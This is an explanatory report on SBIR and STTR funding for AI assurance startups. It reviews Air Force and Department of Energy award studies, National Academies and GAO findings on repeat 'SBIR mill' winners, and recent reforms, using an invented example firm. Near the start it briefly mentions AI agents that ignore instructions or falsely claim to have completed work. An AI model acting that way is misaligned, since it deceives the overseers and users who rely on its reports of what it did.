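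The most likely explanation is that firms propose what agencies ask for. In their 2024 calls, the Air Force and Army asked for defences against attack, tests of data and models, and measures of risk. A firm could propose a test for deception under an open topic, but it would have to find a military user who already saw deception as a problem. It would also need access to a frontier model, and some tests need more access than the developer sells to ordinary customers.

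Commercial buyers have moved faster. Otto describes the problem behind CrowdStrike's two purchases as agents that hold valid credentials but ignore instructions or falsely claim to have completed work. These behavioural failures can happen without an attacker.

Firms founded by AI safety researchers may have won awards that a search for "alignment" would miss, because the abstracts might say "evaluation" or "red teaming" instead. The surest way to check is to search SBIR.gov for each company's name, including any former names and subsidiaries. AI safety nonprofits would appear only as partners or subcontractors, if at all.

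DARPA's call for a simulated market of AI agents could produce the first clear example. If DARPA keeps to the SBA's 180-day target, it will make any award by April 2027.

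## Whether awards change what happens to a startup: the studies

HiddenLayer won SBIR and STTR awards and later raised $100 million, but it might have raised the money anyway. Agencies try to pick strong firms, so winners should do better than losers even if the awards have no effect. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants have a working product and reviewers fund exactly those 20. If half of the firms with a product would attract investors with or without an award, and a tenth of the others would, winners will be five times as likely as losers to attract investment.

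A 2000 Cato Institute article that used SBIR as its case study made this objection, warning that a subsidy program can look successful while paying for projects that needed no subsidy. To measure the effect of an award, researchers have to estimate what would have happened to the winners without it.

### Early comparisons with similar firms

Lerner (1999), in *The Government as Venture Capitalist*, compared SBIR winners from the program's first years with similar firms without an award. Over a decade, the winners grew faster and were more likely to attract venture capital. They did better only in regions that already had a lot of venture capital, and winning several awards did not improve their performance.

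Wallsten reached a less favourable conclusion in 2000, using data on 367 winners and 90 rejected applicants from 1990–1992. According to slides that Howell prepared for the National Academies, Wallsten found that the awards had no measurable effect on employment and displaced research that firms would have paid for themselves.

Comparing award winners with similar firms cannot show whether the award changed a firm's outcome. Two firms of the same age, size and industry may differ in whether customers want their product. Reviewers can often see that difference in the proposals, but a researcher's data may not include it.

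Some states add money to the federal award, so similar winners can receive different amounts depending on their state. *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs* (Myers, Lanahan and Johnson, 2025) reviews studies that used these differences. The studies generally found more innovation but no significant effect on employment. One estimated that for every patent an SBIR winner produced, other firms that benefited from its research produced about three more. Those extra patents are a reason for taxpayers to support the program, but they do not help the winner's founders.

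### Comparing firms on either side of the funding line

A method called regression discontinuity compares firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. In the Air Force's SBIR competitions, it works like this:

1. Three evaluators score each proposal independently, and the Air Force adds up the scores for technology, team and commercial potential.
2. Within each topic, the Air Force funds the proposals with the highest totals until the money runs out.
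3. Researchers number the firms by their distance from the funding line. The lowest-scoring winner has rank 1 and the highest-scoring loser has rank −1.
4. The researchers compare what later happened to firms on each side of the line, after allowing for any general tendency of higher-ranked firms to do better.

Suppose the lowest-scoring winner got 241 points and the highest-scoring loser got 240. A one-point difference is almost no evidence of which company is better. If firms that barely won later do much better than firms that barely lost, across many topics, the award is the most likely reason.

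*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) applied this method to the Department of Energy's SBIR grants and found that a Phase I award roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital and increased its patenting and revenue. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), found that an award raised that chance from 10% to 19%. The effects were stronger for firms that had trouble raising money.

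Although Phase II grants were about $1 million, compared with $150,000 for Phase I, they had almost no measurable effect. Howell offers a partial explanation in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Almost 40% of Phase I winners never applied for Phase II, and a disproportionate number of them had raised venture capital. The rules at the time excluded firms mostly owned by investors and discouraged firms from changing their business strategy. The Phase II result therefore applies mainly to firms that had raised less private money, and a firm with better commercial prospects might have gained more from the award.

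### What happened to Air Force winners

*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, *Journal of Political Economy*, 2025) used the same method to compare open and specific topics. The Air Force had run both kinds of competition side by side with the same review process, which made a fair comparison possible.

The main sample consists of 2,283 firms that applied for Phase I in 2017–2019 and had not won an SBIR award before. Of these, 1,227 applied to specific topics and 1,056 to open ones. Howell and colleagues followed them until January 2023, at least 37 months after the last award. An open award paid about $50,000 for three months of work, and a specific-topic award paid $150,000 for nine months. About one in two proposals won in open topics, compared with about one in six in specific topics.

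In simplified form, their model is:

outcome = a + b₁W + b₂(W × O) + controls

W is 1 if the firm won an award and 0 if it lost, and O is 1 for an open topic and 0 for a specific one. The effect of winning is therefore b₁ for a specific topic and b₁ + b₂ for an open one. The controls include the firm's rank, score and topic. For later defence contracts, b₁ is −8.6 percentage points and b₂ is 20.0 points, so an open award raised the chance of a contract by 11.4 points.

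| Outcome by January 2023 | Average for all applicants | Effect of an open award | Effect of a specific-topic award |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD contract outside SBIR, above $50,000 | 16.6% | +11.4 points | −8.6 points (not significant) |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | +11.8 points | −0.6 points (not significant) |
| A patent | 11.2% | +8.9 points | −8.7 points (weak evidence) |
| A highly original patent | 3.6% | +7.0 points | −1.4 points (not significant) |
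| At least two later SBIR awards | 3.1% | −0.7 points | +9.3 points (weak evidence) |

Out of 100 firms that barely won an open award, about 11 more had a DoD contract and about 12 more had venture capital than if they had lost. The award made no difference to either outcome for most of these firms, but the effects are large for $50,000. The award more than doubled the average chance of venture capital, which was 9.2% in the article's results. That average implies an effect equal to 128% of the average, but the article's text gives 178%, as does Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*.

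A patent counts as original if it draws on many fields:

originality = 1 − Σ c²

Here c is the share of the patent's citations that go to each technology class. A patent that cites only one class scores 0, and one that cites four classes equally scores 0.75. "Highly original" means above the median for the patents in the sample.

A contract from any part of DoD counted as a success, even if it was for a different technology from the SBIR project. Pellworth, the invented firm with a tool for testing image classifiers, would qualify by selling DoD a single $60,000 assessment.

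The direction of the effect on contracts is more certain than its size. The 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap between open and specific awards runs from about 1 point to 39. Howell and colleagues also analysed all 21,365 proposals from 2003–2019 for which they had data, including those from repeat applicants. In this larger set, an open award raised the chance of a contract by 7.4 points and of venture capital by 11.2.

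Specific-topic awards mostly seem to have led to more SBIR awards. The 9.3-point effect in the table is three times the average, but the evidence for it is weak. The evidence is stronger for 2003–2016, before open topics existed. In that period, a specific-topic award raised the chance of at least two later SBIR awards by 5.7 points and had no positive effect on the other outcomes. This suggests that losing the best projects to open topics was not the only reason specific topics performed badly.

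A regression discontinuity would be misleading if evaluators could push favoured firms over the award cutoff. Howell and colleagues found no unusual cluster of firms just above the cutoff, and no sudden change there in firms' earlier patents, investment or contracts. The results also seem to hold for firms further from the cutoff, because the highest-scoring winners did not gain significantly more or less than other winners.

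Two of the researchers had ties to the department they were studying, Rathje as an Air Force employee and Howell as an unpaid special employee of DoD during the research. These ties gave the team access to scores that the Air Force never publishes, but they also make the results harder for outsiders to check.

The researchers could study Phase II only for specific topics, where they found no effect on any outcome. Investors may have already reacted when the firm won Phase I. About half of Phase II applicants won, but every applicant that had raised venture capital in the year after its Phase I award won. Investors could therefore reasonably expect these firms to receive Phase II money, which averaged about $830,000.

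### Whether the topic or the applicant made the difference

Almost 10% of applicants to open topics already had venture capital, compared with 2% for specific topics, and more of them were in San Francisco, Boston or New York. So open awards might have worked only because they went to startups that were ready to use them. Howell and colleagues tested this in three ways.

Adjusting for the firms' age, number of employees and 25 types of technology only slightly reduced the gap between open and specific awards, from 20.0 points to 18.6 for defence contracts and from 12.4 to 10.9 for venture capital.

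**The study compared broad and narrow specific topics.** Software converted each proposal's summary into numbers representing its content, then measured how far it was from the average for its topic. The more these distances varied, the broader the topic. In the broadest third of specific topics, winning raised the chance of a patent by about 4 percentage points. In the rest, it lowered the chance by 3.4 points. Breadth made no significant difference to venture capital.

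The third test followed 507 firms that had applied to specific topics before they tried an open one. Winning the open award raised their chance of a defence contract by 16.4 percentage points and of venture capital by 6.2. The effect on contracts remained statistically significant after adjusting for the firms' characteristics, but the effect on venture capital did not.

Openness itself therefore probably helps firms win contracts and patents. The evidence on venture capital is weaker, and the researchers think that result depends more on who applies. They estimated that, in the worst case, hidden differences between applicants could explain about half of the gap between open and specific awards, for both contracts and venture capital.

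Howell and colleagues suggest that open topics let firms offer technology that DoD didn't know it could use, and then show investors that a large customer is interested. Their best-known example is Anduril, a defence technology company whose first government contract was an open SBIR award in 2019. Anduril is a highly unusual winner, with at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023.

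### What this means for the 2026 focused calls

Firms could propose any technology for the open awards in the study, and winners had to deliver only a report on whether the military could use it. The Air Force names the capability gap in the focused calls and expects to pay more per award.

A larger Phase I award may not help much. Howell and colleagues found no meaningful difference in results when the Air Force raised the open award from $50,000 to $75,000 in one round. The focused calls are broader than the old specific topics but narrower than the old open ones. The closest evidence on them is the comparison of broad and narrow specific topics, in which broader topics led to more patents but no clear gain in venture capital. The 12-point gain may therefore not apply to focused calls.

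AFWERX hopes that naming a gap will connect firms with buyers. The specific topics in the study described the military's need in detail, but winning an award under one did not make a firm more likely to get a contract. Focused calls may do better if they leave firms enough freedom in how to fill the gap. If researchers follow winners for 37 months, the first comparable results for awards made in late 2026 will arrive in about 2030.

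### The National Academies' comparison

The National Academies' 2026 review covered all of DoD, but its method cannot show cause and effect. The review compared 5,919 firms that won DoD awards in 2012–2020 with more than 34,000 other firms that did research for the federal government. The award winners were 20 percentage points more likely to get DoD contracts outside SBIR and STTR. For research contracts alone, the gap was 28 percentage points.

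Winners also did better outside government. The National Academies found that 18% had raised private money, compared with 6% of the other firms, and that 34% had a patent, compared with 7%. Adjusted for differences such as age, size, location and industry, the gaps were 9 percentage points for private investment and 23 for patents. Winners were also twice as likely to be bought by another company.

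These gaps are associations, because the firms in the comparison group may never have wanted an SBIR award. An established engineering consultancy that tests bridges for the government, for example, has little use for venture capital. The statistical model adjusts for lasting differences between firms, but it could miss a recent change. A startup whose prototype has just begun to work may win an SBIR award and then attract an investor, both because of that technical success. The Air Force study avoids much of this problem because every firm in it applied.

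Over the same period, DoD gave the winners $13.5 billion in SBIR and STTR awards and $59.2 billion in other contracts, a ratio of about 4.4 to 1. The National Academies warn that this is not a return on investment, since the $59.2 billion is also money that DoD spent. Some of it would have gone to these firms without SBIR. The average is also a poor guide to what a typical firm wins. If 100 firms each had a $1 million award, and one later won $440 million in contracts while the other 99 won nothing more, the ratio would still be 4.4.

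Firms with one or two Phase I awards did modestly better than the comparison group at getting other DoD contracts, and firms with five or more did much better. The National Academies suggest that repeated projects build expertise, contacts and familiarity with DoD's contracting rules. Another possible explanation is that DoD already values these firms' work, which would help them win both more SBIR awards and more other contracts.

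The pattern is less clear for private investment. The National Academies found a statistically significant association for firms with fewer than five awards and for those with 40 or more, but not for those in between.

Five awards would be a poor target for an assurance startup. At DoD's 24% success rate for specific topics, a startup would need to submit about 21 proposals to win five. If the first cost $24,000 in staff time and each later one cost $12,000, the total would be $264,000. Few calls are for AI assurance, so the startup would also have to take on other kinds of work.

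The National Academies say they "rarely found evidence of direct procurement by DOD." Among winners that received other DoD money, 85% got research contracts and only 15% got procurement contracts, through which DoD buys finished products and services. This is the most worrying result in the review for a firm that wants to sell its tool.

Some purchases are probably missing from the data because sales through large contractors are hard to trace. The National Academies also had no access to records of classified work. If another company buys the small firm, later sales appear under the new owner's name. For example, if DoD bought F5 software that included CalypsoAI's work, the sale would not count as a success for CalypsoAI.

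The National Academies also counted only funding of at least $1.5 million in their main analysis of what winners received later, so none of Pellworth's $60,000 assessments would be counted.

### What carries over to AI assurance firms

None of these studies reports separate results for AI assurance. The Air Force results are most relevant to firms whose product also has commercial customers, because the open program was meant for technology with both military and civilian uses. A tool that tests a bank's chatbot and could also test a military one would be an example. The advantage of open over specific awards in winning defence contracts was 16.4 points for firms outside the aerospace and defence industry, compared with 9.4 points for the full set of proposals.

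CalypsoAI probably won the kind of open award that Howell and colleagues studied, because its first Air Force award, $49,983 in December 2019, matches those awards in size and period. HiddenLayer and Arize AI instead won Direct to Phase II awards, and the study did not measure the effect of skipping Phase I.

The effects may also depend on a startup's age and size. An open award raised the chance of getting venture capital by about 18 percentage points in the younger half of the sample, where firms were up to about four years old, and by 5 points in the older half. But the effect was only 4 points for firms with up to about five employees, compared with 15 for larger ones. These estimates are too imprecise for a firm to plan around, but they suggest that Pellworth, with four employees, should be cautious about expecting the average gain.

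Howell found that energy grants helped firms most when they had trouble raising money. A company that sells security for AI agents may now find investors easily, so an award would help it less. A firm with an unproven verification method may need the money more, but it would have less to show investors afterwards.

Firms that win SBIR awards also tend to be different businesses from firms that raise venture capital. Myers and colleagues compared 10,603 small firms that had received SBIR awards or early venture funding, of which only about 1% had received both. The SBIR-backed firms had about 15% less revenue and fewer employees on average, but nearly eight times as much in federal contracts. They were also slightly more likely to survive from one year to the next. HiddenLayer and CalypsoAI had both kinds of funding, so they are unusual examples for a new founder to follow.

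Patents are a poor measure of success in assurance because some firms would not need them. A red-teaming firm may keep its attacks secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass them, and a verification firm may publish its code so that customers can check the proofs. Contracts and investment do not show whether a tool finds the faults it should, a gap that matters more in assurance than in most industries.

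Cohen, Feldman and Stern (2026) argue in *Nurturing America's Seed Fund* that SBIR serves different purposes at different agencies, so the results may not apply equally to all of them. NSF gives grants and does not buy what firms develop, so Howell's study of energy grants is probably a better guide for an NSF applicant than the Air Force study, although some of the awards in the energy study date from the 1990s.

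There are too few AI assurance firms for a separate study. If an award raised the chance of venture capital from 9% to 21%, an increase about the size of the Air Force effect, even a simple comparison would need about 135 winners and 135 similar losers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A regression discontinuity would probably need more firms, because it relies mainly on those near the funding line.

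## The criticism of firms that live on repeated awards

Some companies stay in business for decades by winning one SBIR award after another while selling little else. Critics call them SBIR mills. A new AI assurance firm may have to compete with such companies. It could also become one, since Howell and colleagues found that specific-topic awards mostly seem to lead to more SBIR awards.

### The case against repeat winners

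The complaint is almost as old as the program. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) drew on a questionnaire about Phase II awards from fiscal 1984–1987. According to the National Academies, GAO suggested that year that frequent winners commercialised their products at a significantly lower rate than other firms.

GAO examined the question again in March 2024 and identified 22 companies that had each won at least 50 Phase II awards across all agencies in fiscal 2011–2020. They made up 0.3% of Phase II winners and received 11% of the awards. The largest winner received 503 Phase I and 235 Phase II awards in those ten years, worth $330.5 million. If it earned the 7% fee that the invented firm Pellworth put in its budget, it made a profit of about $2.2 million a year without having to sell a product.

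The 22 companies had a median of 161 employees, compared with six at firms with 15 or fewer Phase II awards. GAO could link 3.4% of the 22 companies' Phase II awards to a patent, compared with 5.1% for firms with 16 to 49 awards and 4.2% for those with 15 or fewer. The 22 companies also reported $0.89 in sales and investment for each SBIR dollar, compared with $1.15 for firms with 16 to 49 awards.

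Senator Joni Ernst used such findings to argue for her reform bill, the INNOVATE Act, in 2025. According to her office's *INNOVATE Act One Pager*, 25 companies received 18% of DoD's award money, or $2.3 billion, over a decade. In the Senate Small Business Committee's *Ernst Unveils INNOVATE Act to Usher in Golden Age of American Innovation*, Ernst argued that these firms owed their share to Washington connections and skill at writing grant applications, and had fewer results to show for it.

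The charge is economically plausible. Each award covers overhead and pays a fee, so a firm can survive without customers. A proposal team gets faster with practice and can reuse old text. The agency has to spend its set-aside on small firms regardless, and each award to a repeat winner leaves less money for newcomers.

### The case for them

The Small Business Technology Council (SBTC), which represents small technology companies, objected that Ernst's limits would punish firms for being too successful (SBTC, 2025). The fullest defence is *Strategic Options for the DOD SBIR Program* (Gaster, 2025), a paper on SBTC's website. Gaster was lead investigator for the National Academies' SBIR reports from 2010 to 2018.

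Gaster argues that DoD often needs technology with no commercial market, so private sales are a poor test. Progeny Systems, for example, used about $3 million of SBIR and other innovation funding to develop a torpedo that worked better in shallow water. By 2017, it had $379 million in Navy Phase III contracts. GAO found that 10 of its 22 companies mainly develop technology for the military. For each SBIR dollar, the 22 as a group had $0.45 in sales to DoD and investment from it, slightly more than the comparison firms' $0.40.

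Experience may also make these firms more useful. Officials at DoD, NASA and the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that repeat winners may understand federal research needs better, but cited no measurements. Some winners added that they can spread the cost of audits and cybersecurity over many projects. The DefenseScoop opinion piece *SBIR mills are draining America's innovation fund* (2025) replies that most awards are about $1 million, too small for classified work that needs expensive facilities.

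The National Academies found that experienced firms averaged 44 principal investigators with DoD awards. Such a firm can let researchers run a project without founding a company. The National Academies also credit these firms with bringing money to states with little venture capital. That argument is weaker, because Massachusetts, a major centre of venture capital, had five of these firms and the second-highest share of awards going to them.

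Gaster reworked figures that a critic of the program had published on DoD's 25 biggest SBIR winners. Together, the firms earned about $2.60 in other DoD-related revenue for every SBIR dollar, but one firm, Progeny, earned a third of that revenue. The median firm earned about $1.05 in other DoD-related revenue per SBIR dollar, and twelve of the 25 earned less from their other DoD work than from SBIR.

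Gaster answers that SBIR is a portfolio in which a few large successes make up for many failures. This is a good argument for the program as a whole, but a weaker one for continuing to fund a firm that has had dozens of awards and no success.

### How concentrated the awards are

Most winners at DoD are not repeat winners on anything like this scale. The National Academies counted awards for fiscal 2012–2023:

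| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Awards | 21,219 | 13,484 |
| Firms that won at least one | 5,542 | 3,807 |
| Firms with exactly one | 3,028 (55%) | 1,961 (52%) |
| Firms with exactly two | 978 (18%) | 725 (19%) |
| Firms with more than 100 | 17 | 8 |

The 3,028 firms with a single Phase I award received 14% of the awards, while the 17 firms with the most awards must have received at least 8%.

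The National Academies' review calls a firm "experienced" in Phase I if it won more than 50 Phase I awards in an earlier five-year period. Only 8 to 19 firms met that definition in any one year, yet they received 13% of Phase I awards and 14% of the money. The review also gives yearly shares of 5% to 9% of the money, which cannot average 14%, so these figures should be treated with some caution.

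The share of Phase II awards depends even more on the definition. GAO attributes 17% of DoD's Phase II awards to its 22 companies, while the National Academies attribute 6% to experienced firms. GAO counted every award its companies won over the decade, but the National Academies counted a firm's awards only in years when it had already won more than 50 Phase II awards in the preceding period.

These shares limit how much crowding out is possible. Suppose DoD barred all experienced firms from Phase I and gave their 13% of awards to others. The other firms would win 100 awards for every 87 they win now, an increase of 15%. A startup with a 20% chance of winning would then have about a 23% chance. The effect could be larger in a narrow field where one or two repeat winners are strong.

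No more than 26% of DoD's Phase I awards in 2012–2023 could have been a firm's first, even if all 5,542 winners were new. In congressional testimony, SBTC put the share of awards going to first-time winners at around 40%, but that figure covered all agencies, where the share may be higher.

Repeat winners are also more common at some agencies than others. They received 17% of Phase I awards at the Army and 16% at the Navy, but 8% at the Air Force. The Air Force's share fell from 12.7% to 6.4% over the period, a decline the National Academies link to its open topics. NSF, which uses only open topics, gave no Phase II awards to GAO's 22 companies.

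GAO found that agencies with more specific topics generally gave a larger share of their awards to repeat winners. The topics may not be the cause, because these agencies also tend to buy technology for their own use. NASA used only specific topics but gave just 10% of its Phase II awards to the 22 companies, perhaps because it limits how many proposals each firm can submit and how many awards it can receive.

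### What conversion to Phase II measures

Experienced firms turn a larger share of their Phase I projects into Phase II awards than other firms do. The National Academies matched each Phase II award to its Phase I award using the text of project summaries. For Phase I awards from fiscal 2012 to 2018, the conversion rate was about 60% for experienced firms and 45% to 50% for other firms. For fiscal 2020 awards, the rates were about 40% and just under 30%.

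The fall may have causes other than worse projects. The data end in fiscal 2023, so later projects had less time to convert, and the pandemic disrupted research and contracting. The Air Force had also begun making many small open-topic awards, which probably lowered the average.

A higher conversion rate could come from better technology or from better proposals. The same agency usually decides on both phases, and it decides on Phase II before anyone has had to buy the product. At least one DoD component hides applicants' names and award histories from reviewers, which prevents favouritism but still leaves practised proposal writers with an advantage.

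Results after Phase II are a better test. If experienced firms convert more projects because their technology is better, those projects should also do better later. In GAO's figures, experienced firms have a small lead in money from DoD but trail in total sales and investment, and in patents. Conversion therefore seems to show mainly how well a firm gives the agency what it asked for, which has some value to the agency but is poor evidence that anyone will buy the result.

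The Air Force study by Howell and colleagues offers similar evidence for specific topics, but it mainly covers firms with no earlier award. It shows how a new firm could begin to rely on repeated awards, but not whether further awards to a firm that already has dozens are wasted.

### Why GAO and the National Academies disagree

The National Academies concluded that experienced winners are more likely than less experienced ones to have patents, private investment and DoD procurement contracts. GAO concluded that repeat winners do no better than others and sometimes do worse. Both can be right, because GAO mostly measured results per award or per dollar, while the National Academies measured them per firm.

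A firm with more awards has more chances to succeed at least once. If each award has a probability p of leading to a patent, and the awards are independent, a firm with n awards has this chance of at least one patent:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At GAO's patent rates, each Phase II award to a repeat winner has a 3.4% chance of leading to a patent, compared with 4.2% for a firm with two awards. But a repeat winner with 50 awards has an 82% chance of at least one patent, while the firm with two has an 8% chance. The repeat winner therefore looks ten times better when researchers count firms with a patent, and slightly worse when they count awards that led to one. The same effect may explain part of the five-award threshold that the National Academies found.

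GAO's measure is more useful to a taxpayer choosing where to spend the next dollar, but results per firm also matter to a program manager who wants a supplier that will still exist in ten years.

### The rules Congress has tried

Congress introduced performance benchmarks in 2011 and added stricter ones in 2022, which took effect in April 2023.

| Benchmark | Firms it covers | Minimum result | Penalty for one year |
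|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, conversion | 21 or more Phase I awards in 5 years | One Phase II for every four Phase I | No new Phase I or D2P2 proposals |
| 2011, commercialisation | 16 or more Phase II awards in 10 years | An average of $100,000 in sales and investment per Phase II award, or patents | No new Phase I or D2P2 proposals |
| 2022, conversion | 51 or more Phase I awards in 5 years | One Phase II for every two Phase I | At most 20 Phase I and D2P2 awards from each agency |
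| 2022, commercialisation | 51 or more Phase II awards in 10 years | An average of $250,000 per Phase II award, or $450,000 for firms with more than 100 | At most 20 Phase I and D2P2 awards from each agency |

None of this affects a startup with a handful of awards, and it hardly affects the repeat winners. Six companies missed the 2022 benchmarks in the first year. The Congressional Research Service describes all six as ineligible for future awards, but under the rules as GAO explains them, the only penalty is a limit of 20 awards from one agency. GAO found that three of the six might no longer be eligible for the programs anyway and that a fourth did not plan to seek more than 20, so the limit was likely to affect only two.

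GAO also estimated that if the 2022 conversion benchmark had applied in earlier years, five companies would have lost 165 DoD awards worth $27.5 million, about 2% of DoD's Phase I money in those years. *INNOVATE SBIR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise judges the penalties insignificant.

The conversion benchmark is also easy to meet without good projects. One Phase I award can lead to two Phase II awards, and the SBA divides a firm's total Phase II awards by its total Phase I awards. A firm with 24 Phase I awards could fail on 21 of them, win two Phase II awards for each of the other three, and still pass the 2011 benchmark with a ratio of 0.25. Five of the ten companies that GAO interviewed said they could respond to the stricter benchmark by choosing lower-risk ideas, which would be a bad result for a program meant to fund uncertain research.

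The National Academies and GAO differ on what counts as commercialisation under the 2022 rule. The National Academies say the rule excludes sales to the government, and object that it therefore penalises firms that sell to DoD. GAO describes the rule as covering sales and investment generally, and suggests that firms could meet it by seeking federal contracts. A company close to the threshold should get a written answer from the SBA on whether government sales count.

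Ernst's bill would have gone much further by capping each company's lifetime awards at $75 million. In fiscal 2011–2020 alone, 21 of GAO's 22 companies received more than that, in 2022 dollars. A startup would reach the cap after about 31 complete projects at the Air Force's current ceilings.

A lifetime cap applies regardless of a firm's results. Progeny received $76.4 million in SBIR awards over the decade that Gaster examined, so it would have exceeded the cap despite earning 27 times as much from other DoD work. Another provision of the Senate bill was better aimed. It would have required a firm with 25 Phase II awards to have more revenue from other sources than it had received from SBIR and STTR, and to get 65% of its receipts over three years from outside the programs.

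A rival bill would have required a yearly assessment of each firm with more than 50 Phase II awards in nine years, instead of a lifetime cap. Congress left the cap out of the 2026 act, though a later bill could bring it back.

### Proposal caps from fiscal 2027

The 2026 act instead limits how many proposals a firm can submit. Each agency chooses whether to count proposals per fiscal year, per solicitation (a release that may contain many topics) or per topic. According to Crowell & Moring, an agency can waive its limit for urgent topics, up to 5% of its topics a year.

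DoD's limit of one proposal per topic is looser than the Air Force rule it replaces. AFWERX told applicants in April 2026 that its limit would change in fiscal 2027 from one proposal per solicitation to one per topic, to follow the department's rule. Under the new limit, a firm can submit up to 20 proposals to a solicitation with 20 topics, instead of one.

DoD's choice of a limit per topic reflects what its suppliers wanted. The lobbyist Erin Neal told Zhang that a yearly limit per company "would be the death of some of these companies", because they win only a small share of the proposals they submit. A limit per topic was also closer to the department's existing practice, but it does little about mills, because a company with 40 research teams can still answer 40 topics.

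The cap is tighter for open topics. A company with ten unrelated ideas could submit all ten under ten specific topics, but only one under a single open topic. The rule may therefore help newcomers most in the open competitions, where they already do best.

A startup with one product loses little under either rule, and the new rule also helps it. If the Air Force published a topic on testing drone classifiers and another on monitoring autonomous aircraft in the same month, an assurance firm could now apply for both.

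In April 2026, NIH's *Notice of Information* (2026) instead announced a yearly limit on applications per company across all of Health and Human Services. NIH replaced that policy in July, so a firm that tests medical AI should check the current notice before planning several applications.

### Repeat winners in AI assurance

The share of AI robustness and verification awards that goes to established repeat winners is unknown. None of the assurance firms whose awards are easiest to trace, such as CalypsoAI, HiddenLayer, Arize AI and Striveworks, is among DoD's 25 biggest winners. But these firms may not be representative, because startups announce their awards to attract customers and investors, and a contractor with 200 awards has less reason to.

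Several of the 25 firms have the skills to compete. Soar Technology, for example, had a DARPA project on explainable AI for programs that help veterans return to civilian life. Gaster's table gives the following figures for four firms that work on AI or related software. They cover about a decade of DoD funding for all kinds of work.

| Firm | SBIR and STTR | Other DoD-related revenue | Other revenue per SBIR dollar |
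|---|---|---|---|
| Aptima | $70.6 million | $276.6 million | $3.92 |
| Soar Technology | $67.3 million | $213.9 million | $3.18 |
| Charles River Analytics | $153.6 million | $241.4 million | $1.57 |
| Intelligent Automation | $172.2 million | $86.7 million | $0.50 |

The first two firms do not fit the description of a mill, at least at DoD. Intelligent Automation comes closer, though the table leaves out private sales.

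A founder or funder could estimate the share of assurance awards that go to repeat winners from the award data on SBIR.gov. They would search for terms such as "adversarial", "robustness", "neural network verification" and "runtime assurance", read the abstracts to remove false matches, and count the awards to firms that had won more than 50 Phase I awards in the previous five years. They could then compare the share with the 13% for DoD as a whole. With only 60 assurance awards, anything from about 3 to 13 awards to repeat winners would be consistent with that average, so they could detect only a large difference.

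Even a high share would not prove that repeat winners displace startups. No startup lost out if the next-best proposal came from another large contractor, or if no other proposal was good enough to fund. Checking this would require knowing which firms scored just below the funding line, and the Air Force does not publish its scores.

Repeat winners seem most likely to displace startups where a topic needs general skill in machine learning and has only one or two awards. A repeat winner could write a strong proposal for a new robustness tool without planning to sell it. The government would then get a report and a prototype, while a startup that would have kept improving the tool went without funding.

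Repeat winners are more likely to supply skills a startup lacks when the work needs security clearances or knowledge of a particular weapon. Pellworth can prove that an image classifier is robust, but it knows nothing about flight control. For a call on autonomous aircraft, it could join a repeat winner's proposal as a subcontractor and do up to a third of the Phase I work. Because the repeat winner would hold the award, Pellworth should first settle who will own improvements to its code and whether it can sell the tool on its own.

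### Signs that a firm is becoming dependent

Winning several awards is not in itself a sign of trouble. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Strengthening the Economic Promise of SBIR and STTR* cites an analysis in which 58.5% of Phase I awards in 2009–2019 went to companies that won at least two. A firm should be judged by whether each award brings it closer to a product that someone will buy with money from outside the two programs.

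| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| SBIR's share of revenue stays the same or rises for three years | The firm has just started a large Phase II | Leave out that award and look at sales to other customers |
| Each award is for a different technology | The firm is looking for its first market | Ask how much code from the last project is in the next one |
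| Nobody uses the prototype a year after Phase II | The buyer's budget has not arrived | Ask to speak to the buyer, and find out when the money is due |
| The firm employs more proposal writers than salespeople | It sells through a larger contractor | Ask for the subcontract |
| Staff would lose their jobs if the next proposal failed | The firm is only months old | Ask what it would sell in the meantime |

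The 65% test from the Senate bill is a useful reference point but too strict for a young company. Pellworth's planned Phase II would bring in about $911,000 a year. If it also sold six $60,000 assessments a year, 28% of its revenue would come from outside SBIR. To reach 65%, it would have to sell 29 a year. The bill would have applied the test only after 25 Phase II awards, so a founder should look at the trend instead. A rise from 10% to 28% over two years is encouraging, while a share that stays at 10% through a second Phase II is not.

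An assurance firm can also become a research contractor without its accounts showing the change. Suppose Pellworth wins one award to test drone classifiers, another for sonar and a third for radar. Each project produces a new report and the firm's revenue grows, but its own engineers have to rebuild the tool every time. A funder could test for this by asking a government engineer to run the tool on a new classifier without Pellworth's help.

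Some founders may be happy to run a research contractor, and DoD has uses for such firms. They should choose that business deliberately and tell their investors, who will probably expect a product. A founder who wants to sell a product could set a limit before the second award, such as not applying for another Phase I award until a customer has paid for an assessment with non-SBIR money.
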